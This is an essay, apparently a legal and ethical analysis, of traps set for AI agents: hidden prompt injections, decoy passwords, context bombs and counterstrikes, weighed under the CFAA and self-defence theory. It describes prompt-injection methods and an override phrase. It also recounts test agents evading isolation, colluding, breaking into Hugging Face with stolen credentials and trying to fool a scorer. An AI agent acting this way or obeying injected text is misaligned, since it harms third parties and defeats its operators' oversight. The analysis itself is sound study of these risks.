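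Perplexity replies that customers are entitled to help. Customer Experience Dive quotes Perplexity as saying that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". The customer is logged into their own account, and Perplexity says Comet stores the password only on the customer's device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Perplexity compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at the checkout. It also suspects that Amazon objects because Amazon makes money by showing advertisements to people who browse the store themselves.

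The comparison with Safari understates what the Assistant does. Safari fills in a form, but the Assistant can also find and compare products, and Perplexity has likened it to an efficient human shopper. A shop may refuse to serve a hired shopper, and it has a better reason to refuse if the shopper pretends to be somebody else. But it would still be wrong to treat the customer who sent the shopper as a burglar, because the Assistant only enters parts of the account that the customer is allowed to enter.

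The appeals judges also saw little evidence that Amazon would suffer lasting harm. They thought customers who got poor results would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. But an order against Perplexity would limit customers' choices.

Goldman warns that if the law enforced every wish a site owner expressed, people would have to check for permission before visiting any page, and owners would claim more power than they need. But Goldman also accepts that owners need some power to exclude visitors, at least to stop attacks.

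### Stolen passwords

An outsider who uses a stolen password to enter a private system is the clearest case of an intruder, because neither the system's owner nor the account holder has allowed that person in. The Supreme Court described such people in Van Buren as outside hackers, and Kerr's objections to broader readings of the CFAA do not apply to them.

Inside a company, it can be harder to tell who is intruding. An employee's agent might use the employee's own login to open a file containing a decoy password. If the login had access to the file, as Van Buren's did to the database he searched, the employee has probably not broken the CFAA, even if company policy told staff to leave that file alone. The company has good reason to raise an alarm, but it does not yet know that it has an intruder.

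An agent might also get past an access control without its user's knowledge, for example by trying a password it found in an old file. The CFAA requires intent, so the user may not have committed a crime even though the agent had no right to be there. The owner could still stop the agent, just as a landowner may remove someone who wandered in by mistake, but would have much less reason to punish the user.

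### Software that anyone may use

A maintainer who publishes a library is handing out copies, not letting visitors into a private place, and the licence determines what people may do with those copies. Link publishes jqwik under the Eclipse Public License 2.0, a standard open-source licence in which each contributor gives everyone who receives the code permission to copy, change and distribute it without payment. Most of the conditions apply to people who distribute the program. They must, for example, make its source code available.

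The licence does not limit what people use the program for, or distinguish between a programmer who runs the tests by hand and one who asks an agent to do it. This is typical of open source. The Open Source Initiative, which approves such licences, rejects any that forbid a particular field of use. An engineer whose agent runs jqwik is therefore doing what the licence allows.

Link's notices about coding agents did not change that, because they only expressed a wish and were not part of the licence. The Eclipse licence ends if a user breaks its important terms and does not fix the breach within a reasonable time. An author cannot withdraw it just because he dislikes how somebody uses the code, and only the Eclipse Foundation may change its wording.

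The licence does make users accept the risk of losing data, and Link's supporters could point to that. But a court would probably read the clause as covering bugs, not the author's deliberate order to delete files.

A maintainer who wants a real ban can publish the next version under a different licence, but copies that people already have stay under the old terms. The maintainer would also need contributors' agreement to change the licence on code they submitted under those terms. The new licence would no longer count as open source.

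Even then, a user who ignored the ban might not infringe copyright. In MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment (2010), World of Warcraft players had used a bot that the game's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that they had broken their contract but had not infringed copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying or any other right that copyright protects. By that reasoning, a clause against running a library with an AI agent would probably support only a claim for breach of contract. The clause would not give the maintainer any right over tests the user had written.

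An open-source licence lets anyone copy and change a program with an agent's help, but it does not oblige the maintainers to read what strangers send them. They can refuse a contribution or accept it only on conditions. NetworkManager's odd word and Ghostty's planted insult apply when a contributor asks for the maintainers' time, so those projects can defend their traps as conditions for taking part without calling anyone an intruder.

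### What the trap-setter can claim

An agent that visits an ordinary public page is not intruding. The owner may stop serving agents or ask them to identify themselves, but a trap that makes an agent delete files harms somebody the owner let in. A robots.txt file or a set of terms puts the owner's objection on record, which makes it somewhat more reasonable to turn the agent away or send it into a short maze, but it does not make every agent that ignores the notice an intruder. If agents send so many requests that the server slows down, the owner has a much better claim to be repelling an intrusion, though only against those agents.

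A trap behind a login would often hit one of the site's own customers. Amazon took a more careful approach to Muse, a new assistant from Meta. In September 2026, it blocked Muse from the store and showed people a popup that read, in part, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Customers lost some convenience but learned why. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, yet Amazon managed to block it, so sites can sometimes block a hidden agent instead of trapping it. If a site really cannot recognise agents, it has a fair argument for a marking trap, since it needs to know which visitors its rules apply to.

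The owner of a private system has the strongest claim that an agent was an intruder, but only if the trap is behind real access control. Mantis's fake login page meets that condition, but its file server does not, because it accepts anonymous logins. Tracebit's decoy passwords are also behind a login, but employees and their agents already have access.

Link cannot claim that the agents he objected to were intruders, because they were running a licensed copy of jqwik on their users' own computers.

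## Proportionality, necessity and who trips the trap

A company that finds an outsider's agent in its private account can fairly call the agent an intruder, but it still has to decide how much harm it may do to stop the agent, and to whom. Philosophers have asked the same questions about self-defense. Their examples involve guns and grenades, while a trap for an AI agent usually threatens only money or files, but the questions have much the same structure at any scale.

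### Whom a defender may harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two main ways of justifying harm to another person. One is liability, which means that the person has no right against the harm in the circumstances. A man who tries to kill a rival out of jealousy is liable to the force that the rival needs to survive, so he can't complain about it, fight back or claim compensation. The other is the lesser-evil justification, which covers harm to people who keep all their rights. A bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, because this prevents much more harm than it causes. The person on the other track still loses something he had a right to, so many people think that he or his family should get compensation.

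Anyone who wants to harm the user of an agent therefore needs to know whether the user is liable, and philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. One of their test cases is a careful driver who loses control of a well-kept car and will kill a pedestrian unless he blows up the car with her in it. Kimberly Ferzan holds that only blameworthy people are liable, so the driver is not liable. Jeff McMahan thinks she is, because she chose to drive knowing that it carries a small risk. Jonathan Quong disagrees with McMahan because he thinks the benefits of letting people drive carefully justify the practice, so nobody has a right that careful drivers stay off the road. Even McMahan thinks that someone who uses a phone that a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, because the caller had no reason to suspect any danger.

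A person whose agent strays into a private system during an ordinary task is somewhere between the driver and the caller. As more people learn that agents sometimes go beyond their instructions, users become more like the driver. But a trap-setter who relies on McMahan's view of the driver is taking one side of an unsettled argument. On all these views, someone who orders an agent to break in is liable, and someone who asks an agent to look up a fact on a public page is not, because reading the page threatens nobody's rights.

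The trap-setter may also be the one in the wrong. In another of McMahan's cases, a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from a nearby prison. The murderer's innocent twin rings her doorbell to ask for a phone because his car has broken down, and she mistakes him for the murderer and aims a shotgun at him. She is not to blame for the mistake, but McMahan and Quong both think she is liable to defensive force because she threatens a man who has done nothing to lose his rights. A site owner whose trap deletes an innocent person's files is in a similar position, even if that person's agent behaved exactly as an attacker's would.

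### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given them exercises in exploiting software flaws, and some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised it was outside their task. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

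OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" in its own report. The agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, and they used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain further access. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day that its agents were probably responsible.

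Hugging Face was entitled to stop these agents, whatever anyone at OpenAI had intended. OpenAI also had less claim to bad luck than the careful driver, because it had already seen a similar failure. From 26 June to 4 July, agents in the same kind of exercise had taken control of an internal software service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed the exercises on 7 July. By the next day, agents were getting out through a different flaw in the same service.

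That does not settle how much harm Hugging Face could have done to OpenAI. McMahan thinks a less blameworthy attacker is liable to less harm, so he would allow more force against a criminal gang than against a company that had lost control of a test. Quong thinks the limit depends on the importance of the right under threat, so he would allow the same force against both. A defender usually can't apply McMahan's rule during an attack because it doesn't know who is responsible. Hugging Face did not find out who was behind this attack until a week after it ended. The safer course is to use only force that would be acceptable if the attack turned out to be an accident.

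If a trap had stopped the agents at the first stolen credential, OpenAI would have lost a test run. Tracebit's context bombs might not have stopped the agents, because the bombs rely on a model's safeguards and OpenAI had switched some of those off for the exercise. A trap that retaliated would have been much riskier. The agents were using other people's accounts, and at one point they passed information through an unrelated company's screenshot service, so the trap could easily have hit the wrong party. It also might not have worked for long, because the agents could have warned one another about it. According to METR, agents warned newcomers away from answers they thought would get them disqualified.

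### How much harm a threat justifies

In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan roughly defines a defensive act as proportionate if its bad effects are not excessive in relation to its good ones. A woman may not use a flamethrower on someone about to slap her for spilling tomato juice, even if she has no other way to avoid the slap.

How much harm a defender may do depends on who suffers it. McMahan calls the limit on harm to a liable person narrow proportionality, and the limit on harm to anyone else wide proportionality. Suppose a man can save himself from an attacker only with a grenade that will also injure a passer-by. He may do the attacker more harm than the attacker threatens to do to him, but he may injure the passer-by only if the good he achieves is considerably greater than the injury.

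A company may therefore cause the operator of an intruding agent a greater loss than the agent would have caused the company. It needs a much better reason to harm a stranger at all, including one whose records happen to be on the machine running the agent. Many traps fail this test even when the person who set them has a real grievance. A writer whose articles an AI company has copied has suffered a loss, but a student whose agent opens one of those articles is a bystander.

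Some trap-setters reply that users of AI are part of the problem. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia gives this reply some support, because it suggests that even small contributors can be liable. A man is drowning his victim in a bathtub, and 110 helpers each pour in one litre of water for a share in a reward. No single litre makes any difference, yet it seems that the victim may kill a helper if he must to escape. But the helpers know that they are taking part in a murder, while most people who pay for a coding agent want help with their code. Killing a helper also lets the victim escape, whereas deleting one subscriber's tests doesn't recover any articles or stop any crawlers.

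Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, defends a principle that explains the difference. If a person's wrongful conduct makes it inevitable that someone will suffer harm, justice allows that harm to fall on the wrongdoer, within the limits of proportionality. The principle covers only the harm that the wrongdoer made inevitable. In an example Cogley takes from Deirdre Golash, Charles Manson's cellmate threatens your life, and you may not kill Manson to distract the cellmate, even though Manson is a murderer.

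Cogley uses the principle against an objection by David Boonin, who imagines a state that deters more crime by punishing offenders' children as well, sparing five innocent people from crime for every innocent child who suffers. Cogley answers that self-defence does not allow this, because the children are not responsible for the crimes. A trap that ruins users' work to pressure AI developers has the same fault, however much good the pressure might do.

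Johannes Link described his line in jqwik as resistance, and some philosophers defend resistance even when it is hopeless. For example, a man surrounded by a gang may shoot one or two of them even though the rest will certainly kill him, and one explanation is that he is protesting against the wrong they are doing him. But he is shooting at the people who are wronging him, and a protest that destroys property also has to be aimed at the people who did the wrong. The programmers who ran jqwik had not wronged Link.

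### Whether a warning allows more

The philosopher Lawrence Alexander argued in *The Doomsday Machine* (1980) that a device may do far more harm than proportionality allows, as long as its owner gives fair warning. He imagines a satellite that detects every crime and reads the criminal's state of mind. If the person knew that the act was a crime and had no excuse, the satellite disintegrates them at once, even for deliberately overstaying at a parking space. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can call it off.

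Most people would say the penalty is excessive. Alexander tries to change their minds with gentler cases. In one, a burglar with a weak heart phones a householder and asks him to leave his valuables in plain sight, because searching for them might kill the burglar. The householder hides them anyway, and the burglar dies searching. In another, a thief who can't swim demands that the owner of a castle drain the moat. Few people think the householder must leave out the valuables or the owner must drain the moat. Alexander sees no relevant difference between the moat and the satellite, because in both cases a person who knows the danger chooses to commit a wrong.

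He concludes that preventing wrongs has its own rules, separate from those of punishment. The person must have no right to do the thing that triggers the harm, and must have had adequate notice of the threat. If both conditions hold, the wrongdoer has taken a fair gamble and lost. The harm need not be proportionate to the wrong, or even the least harm that would prevent it. On his view, a sheriff whose courthouse lawn is covered with 500 sunbathers may set up an automatic machine gun, give them five minutes' warning and leave.

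Alan Goldman had already objected that a warning does not make an unjust act just. If someone warns you that he will assault you for saying anything he thinks false, he still may not assault you, even though you could have kept quiet. Alexander replies that speaking is not a wrong, so the example does not meet his first condition. That is a fair reply to the example, but it does not refute Goldman's main claim, which the sheriff's machine gun gives us good reason to accept. Cogley adds that the cases are less alike than Alexander suggests, because moving your roses to an island surrounded by sharks uses an existing danger, while building a moat and stocking it with sharks creates a new one.

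Even if Alexander is right, his argument does little to justify traps in public content. He stipulates that his devices are harmless to anyone who is unaware of them, mistaken or excused, so the trap is "only one for the wary". Traps for AI agents tend to catch people who have never heard of them, because wary users have limited what their agents can do or told the agents to ignore instructions in web pages. Reading a public page isn't a wrong either, so a trap there usually fails both of Alexander's conditions. A prominent warning could fix only the lack of awareness.

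Alexander himself worries about devices that can't make exceptions. A speed bump jolts a driver rushing a sick passenger to hospital as hard as it jolts a reckless driver. He suggests that drivers with an excuse might be compensated, but most people who set traps don't offer compensation.

Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, uses automatic devices more modestly, to argue that the right to punish comes from the right to protect ourselves by making threats. If we may set up machines that punish wrongdoers automatically, he argues, we may also set up a system of punishment that people carry out. Farrell (1990), in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, agrees with Quinn that penalties should be limited, and calls Alexander's willingness to impose death for every offence "very odd".

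According to Farrell, such a device seems acceptable because setting it up makes innocent people safer and does not in itself hurt anybody. It raises the risk only for those who go on to attack, which they have no right to do. This depends on potential attackers knowing about the device.

Deterrence can't justify a secret trap. A well-advertised trap may deter attackers without ever firing, but a hidden instruction to delete files does nothing until an agent obeys it. A hidden trap therefore needs the ordinary justification for defence, that it stops an attack already under way, as a decoy password does when it halts an intruder's agent.

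Farrell also distinguishes a device from an ordinary threat. Suppose one of two people on a desert island threatens to kill the other if he attacks. The other attacks and fails, then has a complete change of heart and will never be dangerous again. Farrell thinks killing him now would be wrong because it would protect no one, even though it was right to make the threat. An automatic device would kill him anyway. Farrell accepts that its owner could have been justified in installing it, since the owner made only one decision, before the attack.

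This gives people a reason to remove their own choice in advance, and Alexander says so about his own machine. That reason is weak for anyone who sets a trap in software, because a site owner can read the logs, learn that the trap is catching students and remove it within minutes. An owner who leaves it in place is therefore choosing to do so every day. Software also makes it easy to keep a person involved, since an ordinary canary raises an alarm and lets someone look before anything else happens.

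A warning has the least effect when no person chose the attack. Nobody at OpenAI decided to break into Hugging Face, so a notice threatening retaliation would have deterred nobody there. The agents might have read it, but they were already doing something they knew was outside their task. Alexander's fair gamble requires a competent adult who knowingly accepts the risk, and nobody did so here.

Quinn denies that self-protection justifies punishing one aggressor just to discourage others, because that would use the person as a means. Otsuka (1996) argues against him in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*. A trap-setter who hopes to frighten other users by wiping one disk would need Otsuka to be right and the disk's owner to be an aggressor.

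### Blocking, logins and other milder means

Necessity requires a defender to choose the least harmful of the means that would protect the interest equally well. A site owner or maintainer normally has several means that harm nobody's files. A site owner can block agents the server recognises, put valuable pages behind a login, or cap how many pages one visitor may request in a given time (a rate limit). A software project can close suspicious contributions without reading them, or accept them only from people it knows.

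An agent can evade a block by posing as an ordinary browser, and a crawler can evade a rate limit by sending its requests from many addresses. A login drives away readers, and a project that accepts work only from familiar names will lose good newcomers. Defenders do not have to accept every such drawback, because harm to a liable person counts for less. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man can save himself either by pushing his attacker off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping off and breaking his own arm. Most people think that he may push, although a broken leg is worse than a broken arm.

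A site owner may use the same reasoning to justify harming an intruder to avoid inconvenience, but not to justify harming ordinary visitors, whose losses count in full. The owner of a public page should therefore put up with a good deal of trouble before setting a trap that could hurt ordinary visitors. That trouble is often small. If crawlers are overloading a server, for example, a rate limit addresses the problem directly without affecting an agent that requests only one page.

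Whether a harmful defence is necessary also depends on how likely each option is to succeed. Killing an attacker may be necessary if it has a 90% chance of saving the victim's life and breaking the attacker's arm has only a 10% chance. If breaking his arm has a 70% chance, killing him is much harder to defend. Destructive text on a web page is usually both more harmful and less reliable than a login. Most current models ignore most injected instructions, while a login keeps out almost every agent that has no account.

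Tracebit's decoy is easier to defend as necessary, because an ordinary canary, though milder, doesn't protect the account as well. But once the agent has stopped, deleting its operator's files adds no protection.

Philosophers disagree about whether the extra damage would wrong a criminal. Imagine a gunman who chases his victim to a cliff. The victim has a parachute and could jump safely, but shoots the gunman instead. McMahan holds that the gunman was never liable to unnecessary harm, so the shot wrongs him. Helen Frowe holds that he was liable, because shooting him was a proportionate way to end the threat, but that it was still wrong to shoot. Quong thinks that even a guilty attacker keeps a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm that others could easily avoid. Since all three condemn the shot, on each view a trap-setter should stop the agent and do no further damage.

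An owner may have no milder means available because he never set one up. He is then like a man who expects an attack, deliberately leaves his stun gun at home and has to shoot. Daniel Schwartz argues that the man may still be permitted to shoot, as the lesser evil. Jonas Haeg thinks the man's earlier choice doesn't count against him if the attacker is culpable, but makes the shooting harder to justify if the attacker is not. By Haeg's standard, a company that never turned on its rate limits would find it harder to justify a harsh trap for confused or badly configured agents. A volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings has a better excuse, since the duty to keep milder options ready weakens as they become more burdensome.

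A site owner's excuse gets weaker the more his decoy tempts agents that were doing nothing wrong. Ferzan argues that a man who insults his rival's mother to provoke a punch, so that he can punch back, has no right to defend himself against that punch. A site owner who lures ordinary agents towards a forbidden folder and then damages their users' files has likewise caused the offence he punishes. The fake login page in Mantis is less open to this objection, because an agent has to attack it before anything happens.

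### An example with invented numbers

How often a trap harms the wrong people depends heavily on who visits the page. In an invented example, a public page receives 10,000 visits from agents, 9,950 from ordinary agents and 50 from hostile ones. A trap on the page works on 2% of the ordinary agents and 30% of the hostile ones, perhaps because its wording appeals to agents looking for a way in. These rates favor the trap, since they make it 15 times as likely to work on a hostile agent as on an ordinary one.

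Even so, the trap catches 199 ordinary agents and only 15 hostile ones. Suppose each hostile agent caught saves the site $1,000, and each ordinary agent caught costs its user an average of $200 with a damaging trap or $1 with a stopping trap.

| | Damaging trap | Stopping trap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents caught | 199 | 199 |
| Loss to their users | $39,800 | $199 |
| Hostile agents caught | 15 | 15 |
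| Saving to the site | $15,000 | $15,000 |

The damaging trap does more than twice as much harm as it prevents, and 93% of the agents it catches are ordinary. It would break even if it cost each ordinary user about $75, or if about 132 of the 10,000 visits were hostile instead of 50. But ordinary users are bystanders, so the benefit must considerably exceed the harm to them. Philosophers offer no exact ratio. If the trolley problem's ratio of five people saved to one killed is any guide, the trap would be justified only if it cost each ordinary user no more than about $15.

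The stopping trap saves about 75 times what it costs, so it easily passes the same test, but it may still be unnecessary. If a rate limit would have turned away the same 15 agents, the owner should have used one and spared the 199 users even a dollar's worth of trouble.

An average loss of $200 per user could mean that most people lose nothing and one loses an unsaved thesis. The owner who sets the trap can't know in advance how the loss will be distributed. He also receives the whole saving while strangers bear the whole loss, so he may be pleased with a trap that causes a net loss of $24,800.

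A decoy password in a private account changes what share of the agents caught are working for intruders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten agents read the decoy in a year, eight working for intruders and two for employees. If the trap stops all ten, each employee loses $100 in time, and eight break-ins that would have cost $1,000 each are stopped. The trap does $200 of harm to innocent people and saves $8,000.

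A trap that deleted $200 worth of each user's files would cost the two employees $400 in total, and would also pass this comparison. So even a damaging trap can look proportionate if it is well aimed. This one fails the necessity test, because the stopping trap had already ended the break-ins.

### The people a trap tends to catch

The ordinary users in the example are disproportionately people who run small models, because those models are the most likely to obey injected text. People often run small models because they are cheap or work offline, so a student with an old laptop is more likely to lose files than an engineer at a company that pays for a leading model and limits what it can do.

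Hostile operators, by contrast, expect resistance and have good reason to prepare for it, so over time a public trap may miss the agents it was written for while still catching careless and badly equipped users.

Even a mild trap can harm disabled people more than others. A blind person might ask an agent to read a page aloud and fill in its forms, and someone who can't use a keyboard might ask an agent to do all their browsing. If a trap stops the agent, most users can open the page themselves, which takes perhaps a minute. Someone who depends on the agent loses access to the page, so the dollar in the example is much too low for them.

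Marking traps can cause the same trouble. The sum on Lemmy's sign-up form shows that a program filled it in, but the program may have been working for a person who could not have filled it in alone. A moderator will discover this by writing to the applicant, but not by rejecting the application automatically. A visible question about whether the applicant is using an assistant would let such a person explain beforehand, which a hidden mark does not.

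Traps aimed at intruders put security testers at special risk, because their work looks like an intrusion. A company may hire a tester to attack its systems and report the weak points, and the tester's agent may try stolen passwords and faulty login forms just as a criminal's would. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) showed in *Cybersecurity AI* that content on a server under test could take over a tester's agent within 20 seconds and expose the tester's own computer and access keys. They then built defences that stopped all their attacks, but a tester must install such defences before meeting the trap.

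A company can reduce this risk by telling the testers it hires where its traps are, or by switching the traps off during a test. Neither precaution protects a tester who was hired by someone else and reaches the company's server through a mistyped address. If the trap only stops the agent, that tester loses a few hours, but if it gives the company access to the tester's computer, the company may obtain passwords and details of unrepaired weaknesses for every client the tester has.

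## What computer-crime law says about traps

A company that used a trap to get into a security tester's computer would probably be committing a crime, even if it believed the tester was a real attacker. It is less clear whether the law forbids text that merely prompts an agent to delete a file. The CFAA's rules on trespass fit this case poorly, because whoever wrote the text may never enter anyone's computer. But the statute also makes it a crime to damage a computer, even without entering it.

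No court seems to have applied that offence to a protective trap. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) calls the CFAA's application to adversarial attacks on AI "a significant open question". The best guidance is the wording of the statute and cases about older kinds of harmful code.

### The damage offence

The offence is in section 1030(a)(5)(A) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. A prosecutor has to prove four things:

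- The defendant knowingly caused the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command".
- By doing so, the defendant intentionally caused damage.
- The defendant had no authorisation to cause it.
- The damage was to a "protected computer".

The last element, a "protected computer", is the easiest to prove. The term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even one outside the United States. Courts apply it to any computer linked to the internet, as Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar note in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), a paper on whether prompt injection breaks the statute. A student's laptop therefore qualifies.

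The statute counts as damage anything that leaves data, software or a system less intact or less available. Deleting a file clearly counts, and overloading a system can too. In Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union (2011), a union had flooded a building company with calls and emails. A federal appeals court held that a transmission causes damage if it reduces the victim's ability to use its data or systems. Courts generally don't treat disclosing a secret as damage in itself, because the data remains intact and available.

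Courts have also read "transmission" broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023), a transmission can take place over the internet or on a disk, and some courts consider the exact method irrelevant. One court found a transmission where a man had inserted code into a computer system and the code eventually reached handheld computers.

The requirement of intent is stricter. The defendant must knowingly cause a transmission and also intend to do damage, which one court described as a "conscious purpose". Recklessness is not enough, a rule that a court applied when the shopping channel QVC sued a company whose crawler had overloaded QVC's website.

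Damage is authorised only if whoever has rights over the computer or the data permits it. An engineer who lets an agent delete files for the engineer's own purposes has not given the author of a web page permission to delete them.

A first offence normally carries up to one year in prison, but the maximum rises to ten years if it causes one of six listed harms. One is combined losses to victims of at least $5,000 within a year. Another is damage to ten or more computers within a year, which a trap in a popular library could cause even if no single user lost much. The list also includes interference with medical treatment, which would matter if a trap caught a hospital's agent.

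Victims can sue as well, but damage to ten computers is not enough by itself. They must show one of the other five harms, which in most cases means a loss of $5,000. That loss can include the reasonable cost of investigating the damage and restoring data. A student who lost an evening's work would usually lose far less than $5,000 and would have to rely on other law.

### Traps that mark, stop or delay

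NetworkManager's trap makes an agent put an obscure word into a message it is writing for its user. This literally interferes with the user's data, but courts look for data that has become less complete or less usable, and an odd word in a commit message has neither effect. The maintainers also aren't trying to cause damage. Ghostty's planted file is equally safe, since the user can delete it.

A stopping trap is closer to being illegal. Under the reasoning in Pulte Homes, text that makes an agent refuse to continue might reduce its user's ability to use a system, and a person who plants a context bomb intends that result. Albert and colleagues think even a temporary disruption could count as damage.

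A defender who plants text in a private account to trigger an intruding agent's safeguards has good arguments against liability. Nothing on the intruder's computer breaks, because the safeguards are working as the model's developer designed them, and the intruder can restart the agent without the text. The agent also fetched the text from the defender's own account. A prosecutor would have little reason to charge a company for stopping an intruder this way. Someone who put the same text on a public page to halt as many agents as possible would be taking a greater legal risk.

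A maze of pages costs the agent's operator money but doesn't necessarily impair anything. The wasted money might count as a loss, but the offence requires damage, which the statute defines separately. A trap meant to keep an agent busy until its operator's credit ran out would be harder to defend, because the operator could then no longer use the service. Arguing that each page was harmless would not help much, since the same was true of each of the union's emails to Pulte Homes.

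### Traps that delete files or take over a computer

The instruction in jqwik 1.10.0 fits the offence much better. Deleting a project's tests is damage, and the users had not authorised it. The instruction reached them inside a package they had downloaded, which makes it a little like disabling code on a floppy disk. In 1996 a federal court in California thought the offence might cover such a disk if the sender meant to cause harm.

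The main doubt is whether Johannes Link intended to delete anything. The line's wording is evidence that he did, but he says he never expected it to work. If a jury believed that he had only wanted to make a point, it would have to acquit him of this offence even if an agent had deleted a year's work. The CFAA also bars civil suits over the negligent design of software, which protects a maintainer whose bug destroys data but not one who deliberately writes an instruction to delete it.

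The law is clearer on Mantis's counterstrike. Once the agent has opened a connection, the defender can enter someone else's computer without a password or the owner's permission. A defender who looks at the files there is probably committing a different offence under the CFAA, that of intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Seeing the data is likely to count as obtaining it. If the defender then recklessly damages something, that is a further offence.

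The agent's operator never authorised it to let outsiders in, and the defender, who tricked it into doing so, knows this. That weakens the defence that the intruder's own agent granted access. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies but has no exemption for victims of a break-in, which is why supporters of hack-back want Congress to change the law.

### Whether the statute has a gap

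A trap-setter facing a charge might argue that the CFAA doesn't cover this kind of conduct. Khanna makes that case in detail in *Ignore Prior Instructions* (Cornell Policy Review, 2026), though he is worried about criminals and wants Congress to close the gap.

Khanna starts from the Supreme Court's test in Van Buren, which depends on whether somebody went through a closed gate. A person who plants instructions on their own page doesn't go through any gate. The agent does, but it has valid credentials, enters only where its user allows, and can't have criminal intent. The attack can therefore succeed without anyone exceeding their access. The damage offence does not depend on gates, but Khanna doubts whether it applies, because ordinary English may not be a "program, information, code, or command" and the harm depends on what the agent decides to do after reading the text.

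The usual reply is that typed text can be an attack, as when someone types database commands in an SQL injection. Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, calls such an attack "unauthorized and illegal" because the text exploits a flaw to make the server do something contrary to its intended function. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, likens writing prompts that bypass a chatbot's restrictions to SQL injection.

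American courts have not yet decided whether he is right. One lawsuit came close, according to Bush and Gray's *Prompt Injection Hacking*. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service, accused its rival Doximity of stealing trade secrets with prompts such as one asking the AI to repeat its rules verbatim. OpenEvidence later dropped that claim and relied instead on others, including unauthorised access. The case is on hold while the companies try mediation.

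The comparison with SQL injection shows that words alone can break the law, but it doesn't fully answer Khanna's argument. Kerr was explaining when a person enters a computer without permission, and the attacker in his example sends text to someone else's server. A trap-setter leaves text on their own page and waits for an agent to collect it.

For a damaging trap, the wording of the damage offence provides a better reply. The offence applies to anyone who "causes the transmission", whether or not they enter a computer. A web server transmits the page to each agent that requests it, and the trap-setter wrote the text for those agents. The prosecutor also need not prove that English is code, because the list of things that can be transmitted includes "information". Albert and colleagues report that one court described the things on this list as "something that can be sent to a computer to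 make it do something", a description that fits an order to an agent well.

Khanna's point about the agent's decision is harder to dismiss. Albert and colleagues see a similar problem, since the user whose agent fetched the text arguably transmitted it to the model. They think this is a reason to limit liability for indirect injection. They also consider treating the innocent user as a mere conduit, at least when someone poisons a model's training data, but they call this a novel theory that a court might reject.

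Other parts of criminal law also cover people who act through a conduit. Section 2(b) of Title 18 makes a person guilty if they wilfully cause an act that would be a federal crime had they done it themselves. Someone who gives a bomb to an unsuspecting courier can't blame the courier. An AI agent seems even less able to take the blame, particularly if other courts follow the Ninth Circuit, which called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool. However, that ruling concerned access, and a court might not extend it to the question of who is to blame.

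The gap Khanna describes is widest for a trap that gets an agent to send its user's private files to the trap-setter. The files stay intact, so there is no damage, and the trap-setter has not entered the user's computer in any ordinary sense. Prosecutors might still use section 2(b), or the wire fraud statute, which does not require unauthorised access.

Khanna would instead amend the CFAA's definition of "exceeds authorized access" to include compelling an authorised system to act outside its user's aims. This would cover the stolen files, but it might also apply to NetworkManager, because an agent that adds a planted word to a message is doing something its user didn't want. An amendment that required real harm or the taking of private information would avoid this. Albert and colleagues also want Congress to reform the statute, but to protect honest security researchers from it.

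### Words as speech

In the United States, a trap-setter could also claim that the First Amendment protects the text. The closest case Albert and colleagues found is from 2008, when the Massachusetts transit authority tried to use the damage offence against Massachusetts Institute of Technology students who were planning a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free. The authority argued that the talk would transmit information that could damage its computers. At a hearing, the judge doubted that publishing something to an audience was a "transmission", and he thought "information" should have a technical meaning, like the words around it. The parties settled before he wrote an opinion.

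Albert and colleagues think a court would take this defence more seriously for instructions in plain English than for code. They doubt that a charge based on a phrase such as "Ignore your instructions" would succeed against it. But they add that courts may give little or no protection to instructions that the recipient is supposed to follow mechanically.

The students meant to address people, who could weigh what they heard and decide what to do. Link's order is hard to defend as a contribution to public debate because he addressed it to machines and hid it from the people watching the screen. His later line, which openly asked agents not to use jqwik, has a much better claim to protection.

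### Defensive measures under the 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies a more explicit right to protect themselves. Its main purpose is to let them share threat information without fear of lawsuits. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that it also authorises "operating defensive measures". Regardless of other laws, a company may use such measures on its own systems, or on those of an organisation that has agreed in writing.

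The Act defines a defensive measure as an action, device, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected cybersecurity threat or vulnerability. It excludes any measure that destroys, disables, gives unauthorised access to or substantially harms a system or data belonging to someone who hasn't consented, even if that person is the attacker.

An ordinary canary easily meets the definition. A context bomb in a company's private account probably does too, since it prevents an attack and rarely does outsiders substantial harm. The counterstrike in Mantis can't meet it, because its purpose is to give the defender access to somebody else's computer. An order to delete a user's tests doesn't meet it either, because it destroys other people's data.

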